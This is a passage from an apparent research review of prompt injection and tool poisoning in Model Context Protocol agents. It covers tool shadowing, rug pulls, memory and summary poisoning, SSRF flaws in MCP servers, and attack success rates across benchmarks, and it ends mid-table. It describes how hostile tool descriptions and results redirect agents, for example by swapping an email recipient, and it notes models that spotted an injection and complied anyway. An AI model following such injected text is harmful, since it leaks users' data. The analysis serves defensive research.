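where $R$ stands for the model's implicit preference for tool $\tau_i$. The score of each tool depends on the whole of $C$ and not only on that tool's own description. Suppose the notes-and-mail assistant also has a calculator from a third server. A change to the calculator's description can then change the score of `send_email`, even if the user has nothing to calculate.

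The formula is simplified and covers only the choice of tool. But the model also writes the arguments from the same context, so a description can affect those too.

Shadowing is tool poisoning in which one tool's description affects the use of another. Invariant Labs demonstrated it in Cursor with two servers, a trusted one that sent email and a malicious one with a tool for adding numbers. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, it sent the email to the attacker's address instead. The model picked the right tool on the right server and got only the recipient wrong. The agent never mentioned the attacker's address outside the call's arguments.

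In an attack like this, the addition tool doesn't run. Its server only has to answer the host's request for a list of tools. A rule requiring approval for every use of the addition tool would therefore never apply, and a log of tool calls would show only the trusted mail tool. A user who reads the full arguments of each call to the mail tool before approving it might still notice the attack.

The meaning of "shadowing" isn't quite settled. Li and Gao use "tool shadowing" for cases where an argument influenced by an attacker exploits a flaw in a tool's code. Jamshidi and colleagues use "shadowing" for any influence one tool's description has on how the model interprets the others, whether or not it leads to a wrong recipient.

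### A description that changes after approval

Researchers call it a rug pull when a tool's description changes after the user has approved it. The new text can affect the same decisions as any other description, but the user approved wording that the model no longer reads. Jamshidi and colleagues point out that the change can arrive through routine channels, such as a plugin update or a registry sync.

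Unlike in the version drift that Kim and Kang studied, the model reads the new text before it writes the call, so a check that the call matches the current description will pass.

Removing a tool doesn't fully undo its influence either. Li and Gao tested four hosts and three models from 2024 and 2025, and found that a model could still request a removed tool if the conversation referred to it. The host would then try to run the tool without checking whether it was still on the list. A user who deletes a suspicious server would do well to start a new conversation too, since the old one may still contain the server's text.

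### Results and summaries

A tool result can't affect the call that produced it, but it can affect everything afterwards. The visitor's line in the notes can add a step that the user never requested, such as an email to Maya. Error messages are also tool results and can have the same effect.

A tool result can change an argument in a later tool call without containing any instruction. If the notes give an old address for Maya, the assistant may send the email to the wrong place, even though nobody attacked anything. If the user asked only for a summary, a false statement in the notes can end up in the answer. Approval prompts and access rules can't catch this error because no further tool call follows.

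Dabirsiaghi found in *Compaction Laundering* (2026) that when programming agents condense a long conversation, some lose the labels that separate the user's words from tool text, while others keep them. Anything in the summary can affect every later choice of tool, argument and answer, because the model no longer has the original messages to compare it with.

Some agents also save notes to a memory that they read in later conversations, so injected text saved there can affect them for weeks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers from January 2021 to April 2026 and sorted attacks partly by whether they take effect within a single run of the model, later in the same session, or in a different session. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that carry over from one session to another, so their success rates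 provide little evidence about how often such attacks succeed.

### Flaws that vendors have confirmed

Invariant Labs' demonstrations involved a hostile server. In July 2026 Google confirmed two flaws in MCP Toolbox, its open-source program for connecting agents to databases and other services. In both, a legitimate server did too little to check where a call would send it.

One flaw was in a tool that fetches further pages of health records. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the tool accepted a web address from the call and sent a request there without validating the address. The request could expose the user's credentials to whoever ran the server at that address. The flaw's severity rating is 8.4 out of 10. With paged records, the address of the next page normally comes from the previous result, so data returned by one call can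 determine where the next request goes.

The other flaw was in Toolbox's general component for web requests, in versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. The component followed redirects from one web address to another without restricting where they led. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), a manipulated argument could make the server contact a company's internal systems, which outsiders can't normally reach. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 8.0 and says the argument could come from an attacker or "a malicious data-driven prompt". It thus treats text that the model reads as a possible way to exploit a conventional software flaw.

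The rating also marks exploitation as unreported, meaning the assessors knew of no attack using the flaw and no public code for one. Google fixed the flaw by restricting which network addresses the server may contact, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*.

Security engineers call this kind of flaw server-side request forgery, or SSRF, and it is older than language models. It is easier to fix than the unwanted email to Maya, because a server can refuse to contact internal systems no matter who wrote the argument. The fix limits what a misled model can do through that server, though it doesn't make the model harder to mislead.

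Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, reported the redirect flaw to Google. Mohiuddin's earlier paper, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), traces such problems to misplaced trust between the host and the server. The host relies on the server to limit what its tools can do, and the server relies on the host to have vetted the arguments. Neither assumption holds if the model wrote the arguments after reading a stranger's text.

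In October 2026 Mohiuddin published a list of five organizations that had fixed the same type of flaw in their MCP servers: Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the city of Tangerang in Indonesia. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents. One checked addresses against an approved list, but the other fetched whatever address the call contained. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched the caller's address, so the flaw did not come from the original code. Mohiuddin rated the JPMorgan finding as medium severity. Stanciuc reports that five servers run by the US federal government, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still had unresolved findings.

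In May, Mohiuddin had predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all make this error, and the five fixes fit the prediction. They show that the mistake recurs, but estimating how common it is would also require knowing how many servers Mohiuddin examined and found sound. All five cases began with a researcher's report rather than a known break-in.

### From one agent to another

Mohiuddin presented the October fixes as an update to a broader argument about instructions that pass between agents. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from May, describes systems in which agents use MCP for tools and another protocol, Agent-to-Agent (A2A), to delegate tasks to each other. It warns that an attacker who influences an agent through one protocol may gain abilities available only through the other.

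In the running example, suppose the assistant hands the follow-ups from Monday's notes to a separate scheduling agent. If the visitor's line has influenced the assistant, the line can also affect the choices of the scheduling agent, which has reason to trust the assistant and may never see the notes. The scheduling agent's host would need a record from the assistant to find out where the task came from.

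So far this is an analysis of a possible attack, not a report of harm. Syed's June draft lists movement across protocols as an area for further analysis. It also describes a scanner that detected the address flaw on purpose-built test servers, but leaves validation on production systems for future work. The draft was submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, but it is a working document, not a standard.

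The October fixes were for servers that failed to check addresses. They are not evidence of an instruction spreading from agent to agent, although the shared name makes that mistake easy.

Some separate evidence suggests that agents would be receptive. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that developers often design agents to trust the agents they work with. A malicious agent can also do more than a malicious document because it can adapt to replies and build trust over several exchanges. Unit 42 stresses that its work reveals no vulnerability in the A2A protocol itself.

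### Do these attacks share one cause?

Chu divides an agent system into seven layers, one of which is tool execution, and attributes every surveyed attack at that layer to a single cause, "principal trust inversion". A principal is a party on whose authority a program acts, here mainly the user and the developer. Tool results enter the context without a label showing how far the model should trust them, so a stranger's text can gain influence that only a principal should have.

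That fits the visitor's line well, but "every" covers fewer cases than it seems to. The survey includes 38 papers on attacks against the four lowest layers combined, and tool execution is only one of those layers. Chu assigned the papers to layers without a second person checking the assignments, and the search mostly left out vendors' advisories and conference talks. Chu discusses seven MCP studies, including Li and Gao's, under a different layer for the wider ecosystem.

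Many hosts do mark tool results, using role labels that separate them from the user's messages. Ye and colleagues found that models can represent text as the user's even when it is labeled as coming from elsewhere, so the problem in those systems is more that models follow labels unreliably than that labels are missing. Even perfect labels on every tool result would not reduce the influence of a poisoned tool description, such as the calculator's.

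In a comment on Invariant Labs' findings in April 2025, Willison wrote that language models will trust anything that can send them "convincing sounding tokens". This explanation is less precise than Chu's, but it covers both cases because it applies to a description, a result, a summary or a message from another agent.

Chu also offers a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This is a good argument against relying on a single filter, but many attacks on agents span more than one layer. Shadowing, for example, enters through the tool list, where the user rarely looks, and then changes the recipient of an email, where a host can still stop it.

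## Does the protocol itself add to the risk?

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect injection on Bing Chat more than a year before MCP existed, so the protocol did not create the problem. But it could make the problem worse in two ways. By making tools easy to connect, it could lead people to combine tools that are dangerous together. It could also make a model more likely to follow an injected instruction, even with the same tools. Researchers have measured the second effect, with conflicting results, but the case for the first rests mostly on argument.

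### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an instruction in a stranger's text, look up something private and send it to the stranger.

The notes-and-mail assistant has all three. The notes server supplies private notes that a visitor can write in, and the mail server supplies the way out. Someone who inspected either server alone would not find the full set, because the danger lies in the combination. If $c(s)$ is the set of these capabilities that server $s$ provides, a session with $n$ servers has

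$$c(s_1) \cup c(s_2) \cup \dots \cup c(s_n),$$

and each added server can only enlarge that set.

Private data can leave through any tool that makes a web request, even one that only loads an image, or through a link that the user clicks, so this capability can be easy to overlook. A single server can also have all three capabilities. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file. It could also read private repositories and open pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. An attacker could use those pull requests to send private data out.

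The risk exists even without the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The protocol's maintainers describe a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine. They point out that the code tool would be just as dangerous if it were built into the host. But they think MCP makes such combinations easier to assemble because users routinely connect several servers at once, so they call the risk "a property of the session, not of any single server".

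Willison adds that the risk is greater when users assemble the tools themselves. Researchers had shown this kind of theft in more than a dozen commercial products, and the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. A user who combines tools from different sources has no vendor to do this. Installing a stranger's server is also easy. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73 percent included instructions to run code directly from a GitHub address with no integrity check.

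So MCP plausibly makes dangerous sessions more common, but neither Willison nor the maintainers counted how many real sessions contain all three capabilities, with or without MCP.

### The same tools with and without MCP

In the main part of their study, published in January 2026, Maloyan and Namiot kept the tools the same and changed how the agent reached them. They used 847 attack scenarios, 710 adapted from two existing benchmarks and 137 written for MCP. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024.

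In one condition, the agent reached its tools through MCP servers for files, code repositories, databases and Slack messages, plus a hostile server built for the tests. In the other, the program called equivalent functions directly. The researchers used the same injected text and prompting in both, and delayed the direct calls to match MCP's response times.

| Attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP | Gap (points) |
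|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool result | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Attack that crosses from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Attack through sampling | No equivalent | 67.2% | – |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

Sampling is an MCP feature that lets a server ask the host's model to generate text. The specification allowed the server to label its request as a user message, and none of the three hosts the researchers examined showed users the difference. Ordinary tool calling has no such feature, so this is the clearest case of the protocol itself creating a new way to inject text. The July 2026 revision made this harder by limiting when a server can make requests.

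The researchers also varied the number of connected servers, with one always under the attacker's control.

| Servers connected | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 47.8% | 58.4% | 67.1% | 78.3% |
| Attacks that also compromised another server's operations | – | 34.2% | 51.8% | 72.4% |

Each additional server removed about a fifth of the attacker's remaining failures. For $n$ servers, the success rates are close to

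$$1 - 0.522 \times 0.8^{\,n-1}.$$

A formula that fits four points may not hold for a session with dozens of servers, which Maloyan and Namiot did not test. More servers also mean more tools and more text in the context. The researchers report no matching series of tests without MCP, so an ordinary agent with the same growing set of tools might show the same rise.

### The cost of separating servers

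One remedy is to stop data from passing between servers. With no separation, which is MCP's default, cross-server attacks succeeded 61.3 percent of the time and agents completed 94.2 percent of their tasks. Strict separation cut attack success to 8.7 percent but also cut task completion to 61.8 percent. About a third of the tasks that agents could otherwise complete depended on moving data between servers.

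Keeping text from the notes server out of the mail server has the same serious drawback as Schneider's ban on sending after reading. It blocks the email that the user asked for along with the one requested in the visitor's line.

A middle setting, in which the user had to approve each transfer, gave 31.7 percent attack success and 87.4 percent task completion. Those figures rest on the assumption that users review the requests carefully, and the experiments on approval prompts give little reason to expect that. AttestMCP, the protocol extension that Maloyan and Namiot propose, uses this middle setting by default, yet they report 8.7 percent attack success for AttestMCP, the same as for strict separation. Its other checks might explain the difference, but the researchers did not test them separately.

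Some of the risk also depended on the host's instructions to the model. When the researchers added an instruction not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, the success rate of cross-server attacks fell from 61.3 to 47.2 percent, with no change to the protocol.

### Weighing the result

Maloyan and Namiot put the increase at 23–41 percent in their abstract, but the gaps in their table range from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points. The abstract's range omits the smallest gap, which is for instructions in retrieved content, a very common form of injection. The abstract also reports percentage points as percent. A 23–41 percent increase from 26.4 percent would give a rate between 32 and 37 percent, but the overall rate doubled. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) already cites the figure as evidence that MCP systems are 23–41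 percent more susceptible.

The overall rates are slightly inconsistent too. The 26.4 percent is the plain average of the three rates without MCP, but the three matching rates with MCP average 53.7 percent, not 52.8. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiment, gives 53.7 percent and the full range of 16.6 to 41.6 points. It also limits the figures to the setups tested. The main result, a doubling, still holds after these corrections.

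The cause of the doubling is harder to establish. If two agents give the same model exactly the same context, its next-token probabilities are the same whether or not the tools came through MCP. MCP can therefore raise the success rate only by changing what the model reads or what the software does with the model's calls.

Maloyan and Namiot attribute the largest gap to MCP's lack of boundaries between servers. But an ordinary agent also puts the results of all its tools into one context, usually with no boundaries between them, and the cross-server attacks sometimes succeeded without MCP. The researchers held the tools, injected text and prompting constant, so some other difference must have mattered, perhaps the layout of the tool descriptions or the labels around the results, but they do not identify it. Their result may therefore reflect the particular agents they built more than anything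 the specification requires.

The study was also out of date when it appeared. Maloyan and Namiot examined a specification they call version 1.0, from December 2024. The maintainers had revised MCP three times during 2025, and they revised it again in July 2026. The shared context remains, but the rates may have changed, especially with newer models.

### An earlier comparison with a mixed result

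*Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) had already compared MCP with function calling, the usual way developers give a model tools. Across 3,250 scenarios and seven models, attacks succeeded 73.5 percent of the time with function calling and 62.59 percent of the time with MCP, so MCP was safer by this measure.

The total hides two opposite results. Attacks aimed at the model, including prompt injection, succeeded 59 percent of the time with function calling and 68.28 percent with MCP. For attacks aimed at the surrounding software, such as malformed arguments and tampering with messages in transit, the rates were 87.98 and about 57 percent. Which system looks safer overall depends on the mix. If a share $q$ of the attacks target the model, the two systems are equally vulnerable when

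$$59q + 88(1-q) = 68.3q + 57(1-q),$$

which gives $q \approx 0.77$. MCP comes out worse overall only if more than about 77 percent of attacks target the model.

Only the attacks aimed at the model are relevant to prompt injection. For these attacks, the gap was about nine points, in the same direction as in Maloyan and Namiot's study but about a third as large. Even this smaller gap may not be due to the protocol. With function calling alone, attacks on the model succeeded 55.42 percent of the time on Microsoft's cloud and 63 percent on Amazon's, so changing the provider made nearly as much difference as changing the protocol.

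The numbers should also be treated with some caution, because Gasmi and colleagues give two conflicting sets of success rates for simple attacks. One set is 56 percent for function calling and 60 percent for MCP. The other is 45.3 percent for function calling and 38.7 percent for MCP, which reverses the order.

### How much the surrounding software matters

Han, who tested warning labels on tools, cites two 2026 studies as evidence that the software around a model has little effect on its safety. Neither study compared MCP with ordinary tool calling, and only one involved injected instructions.

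In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 responses from six models on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, which are programs that organize a model's work, for example by dividing a question among several copies of the model. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5 percent of the variation in the results. The 15.1 percent that Han quotes beside this figure is the share explained by the choice of benchmark, not the choice of model.

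Half a percent also sounds smaller than it is. For two equally large groups of yes-or-no results, with success rates $p_0$ and $p_1$ and an average of $\bar p$, the share of the variance explained by the group is

$$\frac{(p_1 - p_0)^2 / 4}{\bar p\,(1 - \bar p)}.$$

Maloyan and Namiot's overall rate doubled from 26.4 to 52.8 percent, but the share is only about 7 percent. At the same average rate, a share of 0.5 percent would correspond to a gap of about 7 percentage points.

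One of Gringras's scaffolds did have an effect of about that size. It broke questions into parts, usually dropping the multiple-choice options, and lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, opposite changes that an average across models would hide.

The second study, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), is much closer to the subject. It tested 45 attack scenarios with 18 models in 12 setups. Eleven setups used a framework (ready-made code for building agents), and the twelfth connected to the model without one. Attack success rates in nine setups, including the one without a framework, were within three percentage points of one another, while the rates for different models ranged from 0.4 to 49.7 percent. On average, the choice of model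 mattered far more than the choice of framework.

For an individual model, though, the framework could matter a lot. Across the same nine setups, the median gap between a model's best and worst results was 10.2 points, and the gap for Llama 4 Maverick was 36.5 points.

The three remaining frameworks differed more because each changed what the model read or what happened to its calls, which are also the two ways MCP could have an effect. Pydantic AI refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the 45 scenarios before the model ran. AG2 rarely completed the outgoing call that an attack needed. Attacks succeeded most often in smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code instead of in the usual structured format.

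All 12 setups received their tools from MCP servers, so Shaikh and Montaruli's results cannot show how much MCP adds to the risk. They do put an upper limit on it for the most resistant models. Attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded 0.4 percent of the time with MCP. The rate without MCP could not have been below zero, so MCP can have added at most 0.4 percentage points for that model and those attacks. The effect could be much larger for a model with a rate near 50 percent.

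### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would use current models and the July 2026 specification, and would change only how the tools are connected. The tools, their descriptions and their order would stay the same, as would the role labels, the injected text and its position, and the rules for user approval. The researchers would save the exact text the model read in each run. If that text was the same for both connection methods, any reliable difference in outcomes would have to come from how the host or server handled the calls. If the text differed, the researchers could remove the differences one at a time to find which one affected the outcomes.

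The number of tools and the number of servers would need separate tests. For example, an agent could have ten tools from one server in one run and the same ten from five servers in another. Each test should also measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, since an agent that can't use its tools will resist most attacks.

Such a test would still miss the effect that Willison and MCP's maintainers describe, because it would keep the set of tools fixed. Let $T_0$ be the tools that people would connect without MCP, $T_1$ the tools they connect with it, and $R$ the resulting risk. The total change is

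$$R(T_1, \text{MCP}) - R(T_0, \text{direct}) = \underbrace{R(T_0, \text{MCP}) - R(T_0, \text{direct})}_{\text{same tools, different connection}} + \underbrace{R(T_1, \text{MCP}) - R(T_0, \text{MCP})}_{\text{different tools, same connection}}.$$

Maloyan and Namiot's main comparison addresses the first difference, as does that of Gasmi and colleagues. Measuring the second would require records of which tools people connect and how often a session has private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The server-count experiment suggests that the second difference could be large, because going from two servers to five raised attack success by about 20 points with no change of protocol.

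## How often do injected instructions succeed?

In tests published since August 2025, injected instructions have succeeded anywhere from almost never to nearly every time. The rate depends on the model, the attack, and what the researchers counted as a success.

### MCPTox and the models of 2025

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large measurement of tool poisoning. The researchers added a poisoned tool to the tool lists of 45 real MCP servers, which had 353 tools in all. They then gave the model an ordinary request, such as to create a file or send an email. The attack succeeded if the model used one of the legitimate tools to carry out the instruction in the poisoned tool's description.

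Across 20 settings (16 models, four of them tested with reasoning both on and off), the average attack success rate was 36.5 percent. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8 percent. Attacks that changed an argument in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, with an average of 46.7 percent. Models rarely refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the highest refusal rate, did so in less than 3 percent of cases. Developers have since replaced nearly all of these models, so the rates are mostly of historical interest.

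The paper reports 1,348 test cases, but the counts in its table of attack types add up to 1,497. It isn't clear which total the percentages are based on.

The reported success rate also depends on how attacks are scored. In 18.9 percent of the failed attacks, the model tried to call the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues counted these as failures because they had designed the attacks to work only through legitimate tools, but a user would probably not consider them safe.

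The researchers also took instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that puts them in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B, these succeeded 0.1 percent of the time with reasoning on and never with it off. The descriptions written for MCPTox succeeded 41.8 percent of the time with reasoning on and 14.0 percent with it off on the same model. Syed and Yasaei found that instructions worked better in descriptions than in results, but they used different texts in the two places, so the findings need not conflict. A low success rate for text moved from one place to another is weak evidence that the new place is safe, because text that works in one can fail in the other.

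### Twelve frameworks and eighteen models

Wang and colleagues recorded which calls the models wrote, without checking what the calls would do. In their November 2026 study of agent frameworks, Shaikh and Montaruli ran the tools. They connected each agent to a legitimate server, with tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious one. The agent could also read a folder containing a planted secret. A separate web server stood in for the attacker's computer and logged any contact.

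With 12 setups, 18 models and 45 scenarios, there were 9,720 combinations. Of these, 237 ended in errors and 268 were skipped, mostly because four frameworks did not support GPT-5.5. That left 9,215 scored cases, and the attack succeeded in 2,113 of them:

$$\frac{2{,}113}{9{,}215} \approx 22.9\%$$

The researchers sorted the successes by the strongest evidence they had for each.

| Strongest evidence | Cases | Share of successes | Share of all scored cases |
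|---|---|---|---|
| The agent made a tool call that served the attack | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| The attacker's computer also logged contact | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The planted secret arrived there | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| All successes | 2,113 | 100% | 22.9% |

Confirmed theft therefore occurred in only 2.8 percent of scored cases, but this figure probably understates the danger. In 1,067 cases from the first row, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call and sent nothing further. A real attacker running that server would have received whatever the call contained. The 22.9 percent also includes 290 cases in which the agent read the planted file but no data left the machine.

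The overall rate is fairly reliable. Shaikh and Montaruli checked 1,259 transcripts by hand, and a second run of the whole experiment changed the rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The rate would be 22.4 percent if every error were counted as a failed attack and 24.9 percent if every error were counted as a success.

The rates for individual models vary far more.

| Model | Successful attacks | Scored cases | Attack success rate |
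|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22 | 534 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 | 530 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | 129 | 530 | 24.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 133 | 473 | 28.1% |
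| Qwen3-Next-80B | 159 | 533 | 29.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 183 | 533 | 34.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201 | 527 | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 | 529 | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 | 533 | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Fable 5's rate is based on two successful attacks, and 75 of its 540 cases have no score. In most of those, the provider's filter blocked the request before the model produced anything, so no file could leak. Counting the blocked requests as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5 percent.

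Refusals have become much more common in some models. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused and cited the poisoned description in 223 of its 530 cases (42 percent), while every model in MCPTox did so in less than 3 percent. But recognizing an attack doesn't always stop it. In four of the ten successful attacks on Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

Some of the low rates may have other causes. The researchers didn't measure how often the agents completed ordinary tasks, so a model that rarely used its tools successfully would look resistant. They also based the scenarios on published attacks, and a developer may have trained its model on similar ones. Each test was a single exchange, and 26 of the 45 scenarios put the instruction in a tool description, so the overall rate is weaker evidence about long conversations or instructions in tool results.

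An attack success rate from one test is a poor guide to results in another. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 70.9 percent in MCPTox and 3.6 percent here. The attacks, the surrounding software and the definition of success all differed, and neither study shows which of these caused the gap.

### What vendors did with the findings

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organizations before publishing, and all five were rejected.

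The maintainers of MCP's software development kit replied that the host's review of tool calls is the protection against a changed description. LangChain, the most widely downloaded of the tested frameworks, rejected two reports. It considers its library a channel that should pass on a server's information unchanged. The second report said that the library did not check a call's arguments against the input schema for any MCP tool, and LangChain replied that this was intended.

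Microsoft responded about AutoGen, which is related to the AG2 framework in the tests. It said that an attacker would already have to control an MCP server, and that AutoGen's documentation describes those servers as trusted. Haystack's developer, deepset, took much the same view but promised to make the implications clearer in its documentation.

Each answer is defensible by itself, since a library that silently rewrote tool descriptions would cause other problems, and a company that has vetted its servers may be right to trust them. But together the answers leave the checking to the host and its user, and Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts showed that users can be a weak safeguard. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that nobody in the chain accepts responsibility for tool poisoning.

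### Attacks at other stages

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, tested attacks in tool descriptions, in the arguments that a tool requests and in the results that it returns. They ran 2,000 attack cases on ten models, with working tools. They checked whether each attack had succeeded by inspecting the agent's workspace, for example to see whether a file had changed.

The average success rate was 40.35 percent. Five of the 12 attack types used a single method, and the other seven were combinations.

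| Where the attack acts | Average of ten models | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | 20.2% | 48.9% | 66.9% |
| Arguments the tool requests | 76.5% | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| Result from a hostile server, first type | 45.7% | 0.3% | 46.9% |
| Result from a hostile server, second type | 39.2% | 1.3% | 65.9% |
| Outside document that an honest tool retrieves | 20.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% |

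GPT-5 almost never followed an instruction in a hostile server's result, but it nearly always supplied an unnecessary tool argument. Its overall average of 37.2 percent is therefore far from its rate for either behaviour.

The high rate for arguments is also less alarming because a successful attack can do little harm. In the paper's example, the tool's arguments include the name of the language model, which the tool doesn't need. Supplying the name leaks information, but does much less harm than sending out a password or deleting a file. The average counts each of the 12 attack types equally, however serious the result.

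Zhang and colleagues also combine security and usefulness in one number. If $U$ is the share of user tasks that the agent completes while under attack, their measure is

$$\text{net resilient performance} = U \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

GPT-5 completed 84.3 percent of its tasks, so its score is $0.843 \times (1 - 0.372)$, or about 53 percent, the best of the ten. An agent that did nothing would score zero. The formula still gives every successful attack the same weight, and a high score would be of little use to a company that can't tolerate any leak of its files.

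The paper's introduction is inconsistent with its results table. The introduction refers to nine models and a peak success rate of 75.83 percent, but the table lists ten models, with a highest average of 60.94 percent and several individual rates above 90 percent.

### Are more capable models easier to attack?

Wang et al. and Zhang et al. both concluded that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable. The clearest support in MCPTox comes from the Qwen3 models, which can run with or without a reasoning step.

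| Qwen3 model | Attack success without reasoning | Attack success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235B | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the rate at every size, and the average rose from 15.0 to 44.5 percent. The effect of size was much less regular. The 32B model was the most vulnerable of the four, ahead of the largest, and the 14B model was less vulnerable than the 8B model. Size doesn't predict the rate well across developers either. Phi-4, a fairly small model from Microsoft, had a rate of 70.2 percent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 34.3 percent.

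In MSB, models that completed more user tasks generally also carried out more attacks. The correlation between the two rates across the ten models is about 0.8. GPT-5 is the main exception, with the second-highest task completion and a below-average attack success rate.

Much of this pattern arises because an attack works only if the model can choose the right tool and fill in the arguments correctly. A weak model may fail at the attacker's task for the same reason it fails at the user's, and improving the model removes that accidental protection.

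By 2026, capability alone was a poor predictor of how often a model followed injected instructions. In the cross-framework study, Anthropic's three newest models all had rates below 2 percent, while the older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had rates of 12.5 and 14.5 percent. But Mistral Large 3 followed injected instructions about twice as often as Mistral Large 2, and more often than the much smaller Ministral 3 14B. Shaikh and Montaruli think the difference between the companies comes mainly from how much each invests in alignment, though they had no measure of that investment. Their results do show that a more capable model is not necessarily easier to attack.

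### How a test can mislead

A test can report successful attacks that never happened. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) found this problem in their own experiment. They gave four small open models a set of tools, sometimes with hostile text in the tool descriptions or in a summary of what the tools could do. A scoring program labelled each run.

The program recorded a successful attack if hostile text was present and the agent had used at least two tools. It did not check whether the user had asked for those actions. Suppose the user asks the notes-and-mail assistant to send Monday's notes to Maya, and the mail tool's description contains a hostile line. The assistant ignores the line, reads the notes and sends them to Maya, as asked. The program would record a successful attack, though it would have recorded the same two calls as harmless without the hostile line.

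Ahmed and Abbas propose a simple test for this error. Let $B$ be what the agent did and $T$ the version of the text that it received. A scoring rule $f$ for the agent's behaviour should satisfy

$$f(B, T_0) = f(B, T_1),$$

so changing only the record of which text the agent received must leave the score the same. Their original program failed. A rule can pass and still be wrong, for example if it misjudges what the user authorized.

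They rescored everything from the agents' actions and the users' permissions. Of 70 runs labelled as a successful or attempted attack, 58 were authorized work. The remaining violations were three real transfers of protected data, which the old program had labelled separately as critical, and one message that the agent forwarded without permission. All four came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

The experiment's 10,200 recorded runs also included only 180 distinct requests, which came from 15 underlying tasks. The models always chose the most probable next token, so repeating a request produced the same answer and added no new evidence. Some of the planned attack texts never reached the models. The recorded "defence" conditions didn't change the prompts, so the "defended" runs were identical to the undefended ones.

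Of the 180 requests, 84 had no usable outcome, including all 45 for a Mistral model whose output did not fit the test software. Counting those 45 as resisted attacks would have given Mistral a perfect score even though its agent didn't work. The main result, three transfers, is 1.7 percent of all 180 requests but 3.1 percent of the 96 usable ones. Ahmed and Abbas don't present either figure as an estimate of how often such attacks succeed elsewhere.

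In *MCPSECBENCH*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 17 attacks 15 times each on three platforms. Their tool-poisoning attack succeeded every time on Claude Desktop running Opus 4.5, on Cursor, and on an OpenAI system with GPT-4.1. Claude Desktop also resisted their basic prompt-injection attack all 15 times. The outcomes were repeatable, but they don't show that every poisoned description would work on Opus 4.5, because all 15 tool-poisoning runs used the same attack.

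The cross-framework study's scoring is sounder because the program checks the agent's actions for the attacker's address, the secret or the planted file. But the study included no runs with clean descriptions. Some of the 290 agents that only read the planted file might have opened it even with a clean description. Syed and Yasaei ran such a control for their Safety Asymmetry Score.

### What developers report

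Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The press and company blogs have reported several of these figures.

| Model | Test | Conditions | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% attack success |
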